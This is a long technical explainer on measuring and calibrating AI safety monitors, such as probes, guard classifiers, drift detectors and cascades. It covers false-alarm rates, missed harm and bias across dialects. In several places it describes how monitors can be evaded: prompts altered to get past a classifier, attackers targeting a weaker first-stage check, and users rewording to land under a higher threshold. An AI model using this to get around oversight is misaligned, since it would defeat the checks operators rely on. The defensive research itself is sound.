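In AgentDojo, false-alarm rates exceeded the 10% limit even though the calibration set was nominally large enough. The probe that read only the last token flagged 14 of 75 harmless cases (18.7%), while a text-based monitor and the combined monitor each flagged 15 (20.0%). Gao had set the probe's threshold at the fifth-highest of 100 calibration scores, so about four false alarms would have been normal. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the probability of 14 or more would have been only 0.17%. Both sets came from the same benchmark and the same agent but involved different user tasks, and this difference was apparently enough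 to change the scores of harmless cases.

The averaged-activation probe had the opposite problem and flagged too few cases. Even at the 10% threshold, it raised no false alarms and caught only four of the 38 harmful cases. At the 5% threshold it caught none of them, though that result is still compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 9%.

ST-WebAgentBench's calibration set held only 23 independent harmless task templates. Even a 10% limit on the false-alarm rate requires 29, so Gao's rule set no threshold. The test runs alone produced 2,237 scored browser actions, but many of these came from the same tasks and so were not independent. Without a threshold the monitor never raised an alarm, so Gao did not report the absence of false alarms as a success.

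Gao's AgentDojo figures depend heavily on what he counted as a case. Each case was a set of ten sampled attempts at the same task, as if a service retried it ten times, and one case could contain both harmless and harmful attempts. Gao also recounted the results with fewer attempts per case, recalibrating each time. With one, three or five attempts, the combined monitor's false-alarm rate at the 10% threshold was between 10.6% and 11.8%. Part of the overshoot to 20% may therefore come from counting ten attempts as one case. The recount with single attempts is weak evidence too, because it had only 34 harmless and 14 harmful cases.

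Both agent tests used one layer of one 7-billion-parameter model, and AgentDojo covered only one kind of attack. Gao had already seen earlier results on the high-stakes and refusal benchmarks, so those analyses are retrospective. The four settings show that a threshold can miss its limit by a factor of two even after careful calibration, but they are not a random sample of monitors, so they can't be used to estimate how often thresholds fail in practice.

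### Estimating how much harm a monitor misses

To estimate the detection rate on live traffic, reviewers label a random sample of alarms, which gives the number of true alarms. They also label a sample of unflagged traffic, which gives the number of misses. Then

detection rate = true alarms / (true alarms + misses)

Overall accuracy is no substitute for separate detection and false-alarm rates, because it can be high even when a classifier misses most harmful content. In *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) built a filter that removed comments containing any of ten words. On 1.7 million comments, of which 5.9% were toxic, the filter was about 95% accurate but caught only 33% of the toxic comments. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report the "accuracy" of automated moderation but doesn't define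 the term. Wei, Zufall and Jia argue that platforms should report precision and detection rate.

The difficulty is the size of the second sample. If a share q of unflagged traffic is harmful, estimating q to within 20% of its value at 95% confidence takes about

n = (1.96 / 0.2)² · (1 − q) / q

labels. This is about 9,500 labels when 1% of unflagged items are harmful, and 96,000 when 0.1% are. In the service with 10 million exchanges a day, a monitor with 90% detection and a 1% false-alarm rate misses 100 harmful exchanges among 9.9 million unflagged ones. To count those misses to within 20%, reviewers would have to label about half of the day's unflagged traffic.

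Stratified sampling reduces the work. The operator uses a classifier to sort unflagged items into groups by score, has people label a random sample from each group, and weights the results by group size:

q = Σ (N_h / N) · q_h

Here N_h is the number of items in group h, N the total, and q_h the share of harmful items in the group's sample. Labels are most useful in groups that are large and mixed, because a group that is almost entirely harmless needs few labels to confirm that. The ideal number of labels for a group is proportional to N_h times the standard deviation of its labels. Nobody knows that deviation in advance, so Wei and colleagues estimate it from a small pilot sample. A poor classifier makes the method less efficient but doesn't bias the result, because people still decide what is harmful.

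Wei and colleagues tried this on personal attacks in six Reddit forums. Stratifying cut the number of labels by between 15% and 42%. In the politics forum, 7% of visible comments were personal attacks, and moderators had removed at most about 10% of all such attacks. In the legal advice forum, they had removed at most 84%. The removal figures are upper limits because the researchers had to assume that every removed comment was a personal attack.

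Savings of this size don't make the method practical for very rare harm. Suppose 80 of the 100 misses in the example were in the 1% of unflagged traffic closest to the threshold. Reviewers could read all 99,000 of those exchanges, but they would still need about 1.6 million labels from the rest of the unflagged traffic to estimate the total number of misses to within 20%. For harms this rare, operators have to rely mainly on test messages known to be harmful.

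Small samples also tend to overstate a monitor's detection rate. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, examined the same problem in searches for legal documents. In his example, a search returns 1,000 relevant documents and misses 3,000 among the 100,000 it does not return, so its detection rate is 25%. If reviewers label 100 returned documents and 100 unreturned ones, the average estimate is 31%. In about 5% of samples, they find no missed documents and estimate the rate at 100%. Anyone evaluating their own search therefore has an incentive to take a small sample.

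If a check of 100 items finds no misses, the miss share could still be as high as about 3%, by the same formula that gave the minimum calibration sizes. An operator should therefore report a range. Webber found that the usual interval based on a normal distribution often fails to contain the true value. He recommends using each of the two samples to estimate the probability of each possible number of relevant documents. A computer then draws many pairs of numbers, one from each distribution, and calculates a detection rate for each pair. The middle 95% of these rates gives the interval.

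Language models can supply labels much faster than people, but their own false alarms become a problem. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a system at Pinterest that estimates every day what share of views went to content that breaks a given policy. It samples posts in proportion to their views and risk scores, then weights the results to undo that selection. The language model that labels the sample costs less than a tenth as much as human review. If it recognises a share r of violations and wrongly marks a share f of acceptable posts, the measured share of violations is

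measured share = r · true share + f · (1 − true share)

When 0.1% of content breaks the rules and f is also 0.1%, about half of the violations the labeller reports are false. The share is far higher in unflagged AI traffic. In the example with 100 actual misses a day, the same labeller, with r at 90% and f at 0.1%, would report about 10,000, and the monitor's detection rate would appear to be 8% instead of 90%.

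Solving the equation for the true share corrects the error:

true share = (measured share − f) / (r − f)

Dobi and colleagues apply this correction when f reaches about a tenth of the measured share. It works only if the operator knows f precisely enough. In the example, f is about 100 times the share of misses, so misjudging f by 1% of its value would produce an error as large as the share of misses. A language model can still help by narrowing down which unflagged exchanges people should read.

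### Detecting a change in traffic

Even if a threshold is well calibrated at first, its false-alarm rate can drift from the intended level as users and topics change. The operator may not notice, because labels for live traffic arrive late or never. But the classifier's scores are available immediately, and a shift in their distribution is a sign that the threshold may need checking.

Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested this idea on Llama Guard 3, Google's ShieldGemma and two smaller classifiers. The detector compares the last 100 or 200 scores with an equal number of reference scores from the start of the stream. At every score x, it calculates the share of scores at or below x in each set, and it takes the largest difference:

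D = max over x of |F_recent(x) − F_reference(x)|

The detector raises an alarm when D, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, passes a threshold. Leong recorded the highest value of D in each of 50 streams of harmless prompts and set the threshold at the 97th percentile of those values.

The main experiment had 800 streams, each with 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from a different source, such as reworded harmful prompts or known attempts to get around a model's safety training. The detector raised an alarm on every stream, but Leong counted an alarm as a valid detection only if it came after the change and the detector raised no alarm on a paired stream without the change. By this standard, the detection rate was 86.8%. With the shorter window, the alarm came on average about 40 prompts after the change.

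The detector raised false alarms on 2.0% to 9.5% of unchanged streams, depending on the classifier. Leong calibrated it on only 50 streams, fewer than the 59 needed to certify even a 5% rate, and these overlapped because they all came from a pool of 1,000 prompts. Some of the same prompts also appeared in the unchanged test streams, so the measured rates are not an independent check on the calibration.

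These rates are per stream of 500 prompts, which is very little traffic for a large service. A service that receives ten million prompts a day would have 20,000 such streams, and a 2% false-alarm rate would produce about 400 false warnings of drift daily. It would need much longer windows or a far stricter threshold.

The 86.8% also comes from an abrupt and nearly complete change, in which mostly harmful prompts replaced harmless ones. In a simulation of smaller changes, the detector caught 80% of cases only when about 20% of prompts came from the new source. CUSUM, a method that adds up small deviations over time, could detect a 4% share but took about 930 prompts. If harm rose tenfold from 1 in 10,000 exchanges, it would still make up only 0.1% of traffic. These detectors are therefore better suited to noticing changes in harmless traffic, which are also the changes that alter the false-alarm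 rate.

Detectors that monitor a classifier's scores for changes are least useful against attacks that succeed. Leong streamed 22 prompts that had been altered to get past one of the small classifiers, and the detector monitoring that classifier's scores gave no valid warning in 38 of 40 runs. Prompts that get past a classifier receive the same low scores as harmless ones, so they barely change the distribution of scores.

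A fault in the monitor can also go unnoticed. Leong limited three reasoning models to 16 tokens for scoring a prompt. None returned a valid score in 100 attempts, because reasoning models work through a problem before answering and these used up the limit first. If the software replaces an empty reply with a default score, the monitor seems to be working normally. Operators should count empty replies as failures.

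### Resetting the threshold

After a warning, the operator has to decide whether to set a new threshold and on what data. In one test, Leong calibrated the drift detector on uniform harmless prompts and then ran it on a mixture that included general chat, code and creative writing. The detector's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Recalibrating it on the mixture brought the rate down to 2.6%. The test covered only one classifier and measured false warnings of drift, not false alarms about harm. The same reasoning applies to a harm threshold, because it also depends on how harmless traffic scores.

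Leong recommends a rolling reference window for long deployments, so that scores from recent traffic gradually replace the old ones, but does not compare ways of handling gradual change. One weakness of a rolling window is that slowly increasing harm becomes part of the reference.

A harm threshold has the same problem if the operator resets it from unlabelled traffic. An operator might do this by choosing the threshold that flags 0.05% of recent scores, since nearly all traffic is harmless. In the bell-curve example from the previous section, suppose harmful exchanges rise from 1,000 to 10,000 a day. The old threshold would flag about 0.11% of traffic and catch 62% of harmful exchanges. Resetting it to flag 0.05% would cut detection to about 42%.

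Another approach is to reuse the old calibration set and give more weight to examples that resemble the new traffic. Leong tried this with a method that outputs a set of possible labels for each prompt and aims to include the correct one 90% of the time. To find the weights, the method trains a small model to tell old prompts from new ones by their internal representations. For three of the four classifiers, this model separated the two groups almost perfectly, so every old example got the same minimum weight and the reweighting had almost no effect.

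Compressing the representations to 32 numbers helped in some cases. When the new prompts were known jailbreaks, the share of Llama Guard label sets that included the correct label rose from 55.5% to 88.5%, close to the 90% target. But Leong calibrated on only harmless examples and tested on only harmful ones, so the experiment doesn't show whether reweighting would hold a false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic.

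Fresh labels are more reliable. When a measured rate jumps at Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues check the change before accepting it as real. They have the language model relabel the same sample, and they send the posts that most influence the estimate to experts. An operator of a harm monitor could similarly have people read a sample of recent alarms. If most of the additional alarms are false, the operator can recalibrate on recent harmless traffic. If they are real, raising the threshold would hide the increase.

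## Which harmless messages cause false alarms

A false-alarm rate is an average over all harmless messages, so it mostly reflects the most common kinds. If one kind of message, g, makes up a share s_g of harmless traffic and has a false-alarm rate f_g, then

overall false-alarm rate = Σ s_g · f_g

Suppose 1% of harmless messages are about chemistry, and a monitor flags 20% of those but only 0.1% of everything else. The overall false-alarm rate is 0.3%, which may look acceptable, but the monitor would flag about one in five of a chemistry student's questions. In published tests, false alarms are concentrated in messages that cover technical subjects, use alarming wording, are very long or are written in some dialects.

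### Technical subjects

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version of Anthropic's system, which used two text-based monitors trained to detect information about chemical weapons. One checked the user's input and the other checked the model's output. On 5,000 ordinary conversations, adding these monitors raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points.

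The system flagged harder chemistry exam questions more often. It flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad collection of multiple-choice exam questions, but 26.05% of those in GPQA, which contains graduate-level science questions. The researchers attribute this difference to the classifiers having too little knowledge of chemistry to judge advanced technical text.

When they compared classifiers of different sizes at the same robustness against attacks, the larger ones generally flagged fewer of the harmless questions in both collections. But they made this comparison at 20% robustness, which presumably means catching a fifth of the attacks, while the full system blocked 95%. The trend supports the explanation but doesn't show how much a larger classifier would help at a threshold an operator would use.

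Few users ask a chatbot GPQA questions, so the researchers also tested 1,000 chemistry conversations from WildChat. The guarded model itself refused 3.6%, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%, about nine times the 0.38% increase on ordinary traffic. That ratio is rough because 0.38% of the 5,000 ordinary conversations is only 19. The chemistry conversations were selected by topic, not intent, so some of the blocked ones may have been harmful.

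### Alarming wording

Many harmless requests contain words that also appear in harmful ones. "How can I kill a Python process?" is an example from XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts that share such words. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on XSTest for four open models and tested them on prompts from other sources. The harmful test prompts and the harmless ones that sound alarming came from OR-Bench, a benchmark for unnecessary refusals. The remaining test prompts were everyday instructions, such as a request for tips on staying healthy.

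| Model that the probe reads | Harmful prompts flagged | Harmless but alarming prompts flagged | Ordinary instructions flagged | AUROC, harmful against alarming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 67% | 29% | 3% | 0.747 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59% | 35% | 1% | 0.669 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 70% | 42% | 3% | 0.702 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 81% | 29% | 0% | 0.840 |

Every probe had an AUROC of at least 0.944 when the harmless messages were ordinary instructions. A developer who tested only on such instructions would conclude that the probes were nearly perfect.

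To test whether the probes detected more than vocabulary, Tsatsos trained a text-only classifier on the same XSTest prompts. It counts short character sequences, so it can learn which words tend to appear in harmful requests but not what a sentence means. Its AUROC on XSTest was 0.728, compared with 0.878 to 0.931 for the probes. On the OR-Bench prompts its AUROC was 0.640, and the probes' advantage shrank to between 0.03 and 0.20. The activations therefore contain some information beyond the wording, but the probes still respond partly to whether a request sounds dangerous.

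The contrast between the columns matters more than the exact percentages, because Tsatsos used each probe's default threshold without calibrating it, trained the probes on only 450 prompts, and relied on OR-Bench's own moderation labels to decide which alarming prompts were harmless.

Prompted language models make the same mistake, even though they can take the meaning of a request into account. The hard negatives of Kramár and colleagues include requests to explain how the 2017 Equifax breach worked or to check code for vulnerabilities. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 0.3% of short ordinary prompts, 14.1% of short hard negatives and 19.7% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. The larger Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 0.2%, 6.7% and 13.1% respectively, while the smaller Flash Lite flagged 25.5% of the short hard negatives. These percentages are consistent with only 149 short hard negatives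 and 61 conversations, so the multi-turn figures are especially uncertain. Flash flagged fewer ordinary prompts than the researchers' chosen probe but twice as many short hard negatives, so the choice of harmless test set can reverse a ranking of monitors.

### Long inputs

A probe scores each token and then combines the scores into one. If it uses the highest score, the chance of a false alarm grows with the number of tokens, just as it grows with the number of messages in a conversation. If each harmless token had an independent one-in-a-million chance of scoring above the threshold, a prompt of 1,000 tokens would have a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, and a prompt of 900,000 tokens would have a 59% chance. Real tokens aren't independent, but adding text to the end of a prompt can never lower the highest score.

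Averaging has the opposite problem. A harmful request of 500 tokens makes up less than 0.06% of a 900,000-token input, so it has almost no effect on the average.

Kramár and colleagues measured both effects. They took coding requests from their short test set and added code until the prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. They had used only short prompts to train all the probes below and set their thresholds.

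| How the probe combines token scores | False alarms, short ordinary prompts | False alarms, long ordinary prompts | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all tokens | 1.05% | 0.5% | 99.1% |
| Average weighted by learned attention | 0.3% | 0.0% | 87.9% |
| Maximum, in a probe trained with attention weights | 1.88% | 43.97% | 0.0% |
| Maximum, trained that way, 20 heads | 1.12% | 82.14% | 0.0% |
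| Highest weighted average in any ten-token window | 0.7% | 1.23% | 3.0% |

The two designs that use the maximum add up the highest token score from each head (a separate set of learned weights). They caught every long attack but also flagged about 44% and 82% of ordinary long inputs. The windowed design in the last row works better because averaging an unusual token with its neighbours makes it less likely to set off an alarm, while a harmful passage can still fill a whole window.

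The two highest figures are weaker evidence about the designs than they seem, because results for some of the maximum-based probes varied widely between random starting points, and another version of the design flagged only 7.8% of long ordinary inputs. The paper also states that attention-weighted averages raise too many alarms on long inputs, but in its results they raised no false alarms and missed 88% of attacks.

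Long training examples help too. An attention probe trained on them flagged 1.17% of long ordinary inputs and missed 1.3% of long attacks, but training cost 22 times as much.

### Dialects and languages

*Not Safe for All* (Kim, Choi and Kim, 2026) tested filters that screen requests to image generators. A language model rewrote 2,400 harmless image descriptions from standard American English into five other varieties of English. An open filter called NSFW-T flagged 15.6% of the originals, compared with 43.8% of the versions in Chicano English, 32.4% in African American English, 15.7% in Indian English and 8.0% in Jamaican English.

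To check whether the filter was simply reacting to unfamiliar text, the researchers added random typos to the standard prompts until a language-and-image model rated them as different from the originals as the dialect versions were. The typos didn't account for the increase, so the filter was apparently reacting to features of the dialects. The main weakness is that a model wrote the dialect prompts. Translating them back into standard English showed that they had kept their meaning, but not that speakers of these dialects would write that way.

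OpenAI's moderation service flagged just 0.2% of the harmless prompts in standard English, but it also missed most of the harmful ones. It detected 30.0% of harmful prompts in standard English and 4.6 percentage points fewer in Jamaican English.

*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) measured missed harm and false alarms in 11 languages. The harmless cases were hard negatives, such as messages that quote hate speech to reject it. The harmful cases were hateful statements without slurs or swear words. The table shows the results in four languages for a list of offensive words and for Qwen3Guard 8B, a language model trained to judge whether requests are safe.

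| Language | Word list: false alarms / misses | Qwen3Guard 8B: false alarms / misses | Qwen3Guard 8B: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 53% / 61% | 26% / 9% | 0.84 |
| Spanish | 37% / 63% | 31% / 9% | 0.81 |
| Arabic | 4% / 100% | 29% / 63% | 0.59 |
| Hindi in Latin script | 0% / 100% | 20% / 77% | 0.54 |

Both systems had their lowest false-alarm rates in Hindi, but the word list had no entries that could match Hindi written in Latin script, and Qwen3Guard was barely better than chance at telling hateful messages from harmless ones. A low false-alarm rate in one language therefore can't be interpreted without the detection rate in the same language.

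A third system, a toxicity classifier, gave harmless cases a typical score of 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese. With the same threshold of 0.5 for both, it flagged 58% of harmless messages in Portuguese and 42% in French, and it missed 54% of hate in French and 25% in Portuguese.

These rates are far higher than they would be on ordinary messages, and the guard models were built to judge requests to chatbots, not hate speech. Two of the three authors work for a company that builds safety systems of the kind they evaluate. They warn against reading too much into small differences. If ten languages all have a true error rate of 10% and each has 100 test cases, the highest and lowest measured rates will differ by about 9 percentage points by chance. The differences in misses in the table are much too large to be due to chance.

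### Unequal records of risk

Some monitors score a person's history instead of a single message. Pollanen argues that such a score can be less precise for one group even when its members are no more likely to cause harm. The pretrial tools he studies count markers such as earlier arrests. If the police watch one group more closely, its harmless members end up with more markers.

The relative difference between the groups' false-alarm rates grows when an alarm requires several markers. Suppose each marker appears in the records of 15% of harmless people in group A and 35% in group B, independently of the others. If one particular marker triggers an alarm, the false-alarm rate is 2.3 times as high in group B. If the rule requires three particular markers, the rates are 0.3% and 4.3%, a ratio of almost 13.

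Pollanen proves a general version of this. He assumes that both groups have the same base rate, that harmful people in both groups have the same pattern of markers, and that markers are independent. The tool flags anyone whose number of markers reaches a threshold. At the same threshold, both groups have the same detection rate, but the group with more markers has a higher false-alarm rate and therefore lower precision. If the threshold is a larger share of all markers than the average harmless person has in either group, the ratio of the false-alarm rates grows exponentially with the total number of markers. He also proves that the highest precision any threshold can achieve is no higher in the more heavily watched group than in the other.

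He then calculates a hypothetical example with ten moderately correlated markers, a 3% base rate and 62.4% detection in both groups. The false-alarm rate is 14.8% in the watched group and 1.1% in the other, and precision is 11% and 64% respectively. If harmful people in the watched group also had somewhat more markers, their detection rate would rise and the gap in precision would narrow from about sixfold to about fivefold.

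The argument's only real data come from 4,743 defendants in Broward County, Florida. Black defendants had, on average, 1.8 times as many risk factors as white defendants, and their false-alarm rate for predicted violence was 2.9 times as high (14.2% against 4.9%). This fits the theory but doesn't show that heavier policing caused the difference. The data also record new arrests, not new violence, and arrests depend on policing too.

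An AI service that counts alarms against accounts could produce a similar effect. Suppose it restricts any account with at least three alarms in 100 conversations, and alarms are independent. At the 0.38% rate for ordinary traffic, it would restrict about 0.7% of harmless users. At the 3.4% rate for chemistry conversations, which is about nine times higher, it would restrict about 66%, nearly 100 times the share for ordinary traffic.

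### Separate thresholds

Raising or lowering a single threshold for everyone changes the size of these gaps but rarely closes them. In *How AI Fails* (2025), a toxicity model had a higher false-alarm rate for African American English than for standard English at every threshold except the extremes. An operator could instead set a separate threshold for each dialect, language or topic.

This works when all of one group's scores are too high but the monitor still separates harmful from harmless messages, and works poorly when the monitor separates them less well in that group. Kim and colleagues' results for NSFW-T include an example of each. The last column below shows estimated results if each variety had its own threshold, set to flag 15.6% of its harmless prompts. The estimates assume bell-shaped score distributions of equal width, as in the earlier example of three thresholds.

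| Variety of English | False alarms | Detection | Estimated detection at 15.6% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 15.6% | 71.6% | 72% |
| African American | 32.4% | 88.1% | 73% |
| Chicano | 43.8% | 76.1% | 44% |

For African American English, a higher threshold would bring both error rates close to those for standard English. For Chicano English, a threshold that gave the same false-alarm rate would miss more than half of the harmful prompts. Pollanen similarly argues that when records are unequal, adjusting the threshold cannot restore information that the markers have lost.

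Setting a separate threshold for each language also takes more data. According to the earlier table, a false-alarm limit of 0.05% requires at least 5,990 independent harmless examples per threshold, or almost 66,000 for 11 languages. Borrowing a threshold from another dataset is risky. Tsatsos set a threshold that caught 90% of the harmful prompts in XSTest, but it caught only 19% to 34% of those in OR-Bench.

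The operator must also decide which threshold applies to each message. Sorting messages by topic adds the errors of another classifier, and sorting them by dialect means guessing at the user's background. Misusers may also change how they write so that their messages fall into the category with the highest threshold.

Equal false-alarm rates aren't always the right aim, either. In the service with 10 million exchanges a day, suppose 1% of traffic concerns chemistry and all 1,000 harmful exchanges are about chemical weapons. At 90% detection and a 3.4% false-alarm rate, about one in five chemistry alarms would be real. Every alarm in the rest of the traffic would be false, even at a false-alarm rate of 0.05%. Under the cost rule, the operator would apply the same threshold to the probability of harm in both domains and accept a higher false-alarm rate in chemistry. Accepting a higher rate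 for some dialects is harder to defend, because the way people write is no evidence that they intend harm.

A compromise is to keep the same thresholds for all traffic but limit false alarms on each of several harmless sets. Sharma and colleagues chose the pair of thresholds for their input and output classifiers that caught the most attacks within three limits. The system could flag at most 5% of single-turn WildChat conversations, and it could raise the refusal rate by at most 0.5 percentage points on multi-turn ones and 5 points on OR-Bench. Separate limits prevent a good average from hiding a very bad result on one set, but the limit that is hardest to meet determines the detection rate for all traffic.

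Retraining can make a classifier better at separating harmful messages from harmless ones. Sharma and colleagues added synthetic examples of permitted topics, including school chemistry and the chemistry of cooking, and robustness rose by more than 40%. In preliminary experiments, they also reduced false alarms by adding harmless topics that an earlier version had flagged too often. Kim and colleagues retrained the NSFW-T filter with equal numbers of examples from each variety of English and found that this removed the dialect penalty. They also used a training method that concentrates on the group with the worst results, but most of the benefit came from the balanced examples. They tested the new filter on prompts from the same machine-written collection, so it may do less well on prompts written by people.

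## Cheap first checks followed by stronger second checks

A false alarm does little damage if it only starts another check. An operator can therefore use a cascade, in which a low-compute monitor with a low threshold checks all traffic and a more accurate monitor checks only the cases the first one flags. The operator accepts that most of the first monitor's alarms will be false. The second check is usually a larger classifier, but it can be a person. Kramár and colleagues trace the idea to a 2001 system by Viola and Jones for finding objects in images, in which a first layer that used little compute rejected the vast majority of candidates and left the ambiguous ones for slower analysis.

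A monitor that would be unusable alone can still work as a first stage. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to recognise conversations in which a mistake could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical or investment advice. At a 1% false-alarm rate, their best probe detected 43% of these conversations, and the best language model detected 55%. They concluded that neither the probes nor most of the language models were suitable for use alone where false alarms affect users. As a first filter, however, a probe could reasonably run at a false-alarm rate of 20% to 40%, where it detects far more. The second stage must then process at least 20% to 40% of traffic, so the cascade costs at least 20% to 40% as much as running the second stage on everything.

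### How the error rates combine

In the simplest cascade, an exchange raises a final alarm only if the first stage passes it on and the second stage flags it. Let d₁ and f₁ be the first stage's detection and false-alarm rates, and let d₂ and f₂ be the second stage's rates among the cases it receives. Then

system detection rate = d₁ · d₂

system false-alarm rate = f₁ · f₂

Suppose the first stage in the service with 10 million exchanges a day detects 95% of harmful exchanges at a 5% false-alarm rate. The second stage then flags 90% of the harmful exchanges passed on to it and 1% of the harmless ones.

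| Per day | Harmful exchanges | Harmless exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| All traffic | 1,000 | 9,999,000 |
| Passed on by the first stage | 950 | about 500,000 |
| Flagged by the second stage | 855 | about 5,000 |

The cascade detects 85.5% of harmful exchanges at a 0.05% false-alarm rate, and about 15% of its final alarms are real. On the same traffic, about 0.9% of the alarms from a single monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate were real. The second stage also has a 1% false-alarm rate, but more of its alarms are real because harm is 19 times as common in the cases it receives, at about 1 in 530 instead of 1 in 10,000. The factor of 19 is the first stage's detection rate divided by its false-alarm rate (d₁/f₁).

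Of the 145 harmful exchanges that the cascade misses, 50 never reach the second stage. Even a perfect second stage could not recover them, so the system's detection rate can never exceed the first stage's rate, d₁. The operator therefore sets the first threshold low enough to flag almost all harmful exchanges and uses the second to keep final false alarms within their limit.

The first check's limit on the overall detection rate matters most when people are trying to avoid detection. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (2025) warn in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that the stronger model never checks a harmful request that gets past the weaker one. A first stage that performs only slightly worse on ordinary test data could therefore give attackers a significant advantage.

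Giving the first stage an easier task can reduce this risk. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes systems at OpenAI whose first stage only detects whether an exchange concerns a sensitive topic such as biology. Recognising a topic is probably easier than recognising harmful intent, so the first stage should miss less harmful content. But it also sends every harmless biology question to the second stage, which then uses more compute.

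### When both stages make the same mistakes

The formulas require the second stage's error rates on the cases it receives, which can differ greatly from its error rates on all traffic. Suppose the second stage would flag 0.1% of harmless exchanges if it read everything, or about 10,000 a day. In the cascade, it flags only those of the 10,000 that the first stage also flags.

| Share of these false alarms that the first stage also flags | False alarms left per day | Second stage's false-alarm rate on the cases it receives |
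|---|---|---|
| 5% (unrelated errors) | 500 | 0.1% |
| 50% | 5,000 | 1% |
| 100% | 10,000 | 2% |

The worked example corresponds to the middle row. A developer who measured both stages separately and multiplied the results would have expected 500 false alarms a day but seen 5,000. Some overlap is likely, because hard negatives such as advanced chemistry questions tend to set off many kinds of monitors. The operator should therefore measure the second stage on a sample of what the first stage passes on.

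Overlap has the opposite effect on missed harm. If the second stage would have caught 45 of the 50 harmful exchanges that the first stage loses, the cascade misses 45 more than the second stage would alone, but it misses no more if the second stage would have missed all 50 anyway. The best first stage therefore recognises the same harm as the second but raises false alarms on different harmless messages.

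Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that a cascade often performed slightly better than its strongest classifier alone, even though a weaker model had screened the inputs. They think this happens because a first stage with a low threshold removes many more of the second stage's false alarms than of its true ones. In the middle row of the table, the first stage removes 5,000 false alarms and at most 50 true ones. The operator could then lower the second stage's threshold until false alarms returned to 10,000 a day, and might catch more harm than the second stage could alone.

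Cunningham and colleagues measured how similarly different monitors scored about 7,000 exchanges from people whom Anthropic had asked to attack its safeguards. The scores of a probe and a text-based classifier were less correlated than those of two text-based classifiers, although all three were trained on similar data. The probe apparently picks up information that the text-based classifiers miss. But the exchanges were all attempts at misuse, so the result shows little about whether the monitors raise false alarms on the same ordinary messages.

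In a cascade that requires two alarms, this kind of disagreement about harmful exchanges would lower the detection rate. Averaging the scores partly avoids this, because a high score from one monitor can make up for a mediocre score from the other. Averaging cannot help with exchanges that the first stage let through.

### The cost of a cascade

If the first stage costs c₁ per exchange, the second costs c₂, and the first passes on a share e of traffic, the average cost per exchange is

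cost = c₁ + e · c₂

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues used this formula to compare first stages for a classifier as large as the model it guarded. They set e to the share of harmless inputs passed on, since harmful ones are a negligible part of real traffic. One candidate was a probe that computes a running average of its token scores and outputs the highest value. Another was a copy of the guarded model with only the last layer retrained, which can reuse the guarded model's computation for all the earlier layers. For illustration, the researchers assumed that the probe uses 0.1% of the full classifier's compute and the retrained layer 4.25%, because the real figures are confidential.

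With either first stage, the cascade used less than a tenth of the full classifier's compute without a significant loss of performance. The retrained layer generally did better, but the probe was better when the budget was below 5% of the full classifier's compute, because it leaves more for the second stage. By the formula, a 5% budget lets the cascade send 4.9% of traffic to the second stage with the probe, but only 0.75% with the retrained layer.

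The researchers measured performance as the area under the ROC curve between false-alarm rates of 0.1% and 10%, with the false-alarm axis on a logarithmic scale. This scale gives the range from 0.1% to 1% as much weight as the range from 1% to 10%, so the measure is more relevant to a deployed monitor than ordinary AUROC. The test data is weaker because some of the attacks came from people who had attacked other models without access to these monitors. The results therefore don't show how the cascade would perform against someone targeting its first stage.

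A second check also adds delay, but only for the exchanges that the first check sends to it. If that is 5% of traffic, the other 95% has no extra wait.

### Anthropic's two cascades

*Constitutional Classifiers++* reports how compute use fell as Anthropic moved from one large classifier to a cascade, and then replaced the cascade's first stage with a probe. Compute is measured relative to the company's previous system of separate input and output classifiers, which is set to 100.

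| System | First stage | Traffic reaching the large classifier | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single classifier | none | all | 150 |
| Earlier cascade | small language model | about 10% | 27.8 |
| Production cascade, January 2026 | probe | about 5.5% | 3.5 |

In the earlier cascade, both stages were language models fine-tuned to read the user's messages together with the answer. The first was an internal model about a third the size of the second, using about a third as much compute, and the second was a version of Claude Haiku 4.5. The researchers set the first threshold so that the vast majority of known attacks would pass to the second stage. They set the second threshold so that the larger classifier, used alone, would flag 0.1% of WildChat conversations.

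If c₁ is a third of c₂ and the first stage passes on 10% of traffic, the cost formula gives 0.33 + 0.10, or 43% of the cost of running the larger classifier on everything. The first stage accounts for 77% of this, the same share that Cunningham and colleagues report. The earlier cascade cost 5.4 times less than the single classifier, but the newer Haiku classifier and a more efficient pipeline had already cut the cost to a third, so the cascade itself reduced it by a factor of about 1.8.

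Most of the remaining compute was in the first stage, so replacing that stage with a probe greatly reduced the total. The second stage had used 23% of the earlier cascade's 27.8 units, or about 6.4. Reducing the share of traffic it reads from 10% to 5.5% lowers this to 3.5, which matches the published total if the probe uses almost no compute. The production cascade therefore needs about an eighth of the compute of the earlier cascade and about a fortieth of the single classifier's. The comparison is approximate because the earlier cascade guarded Claude Opus 4 and the production version guards Claude Sonnet 4.5, and their users may send different kinds of requests.

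The production system also uses the probe's score twice, first to decide what to pass on and then in the weighted average mentioned earlier:

z = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

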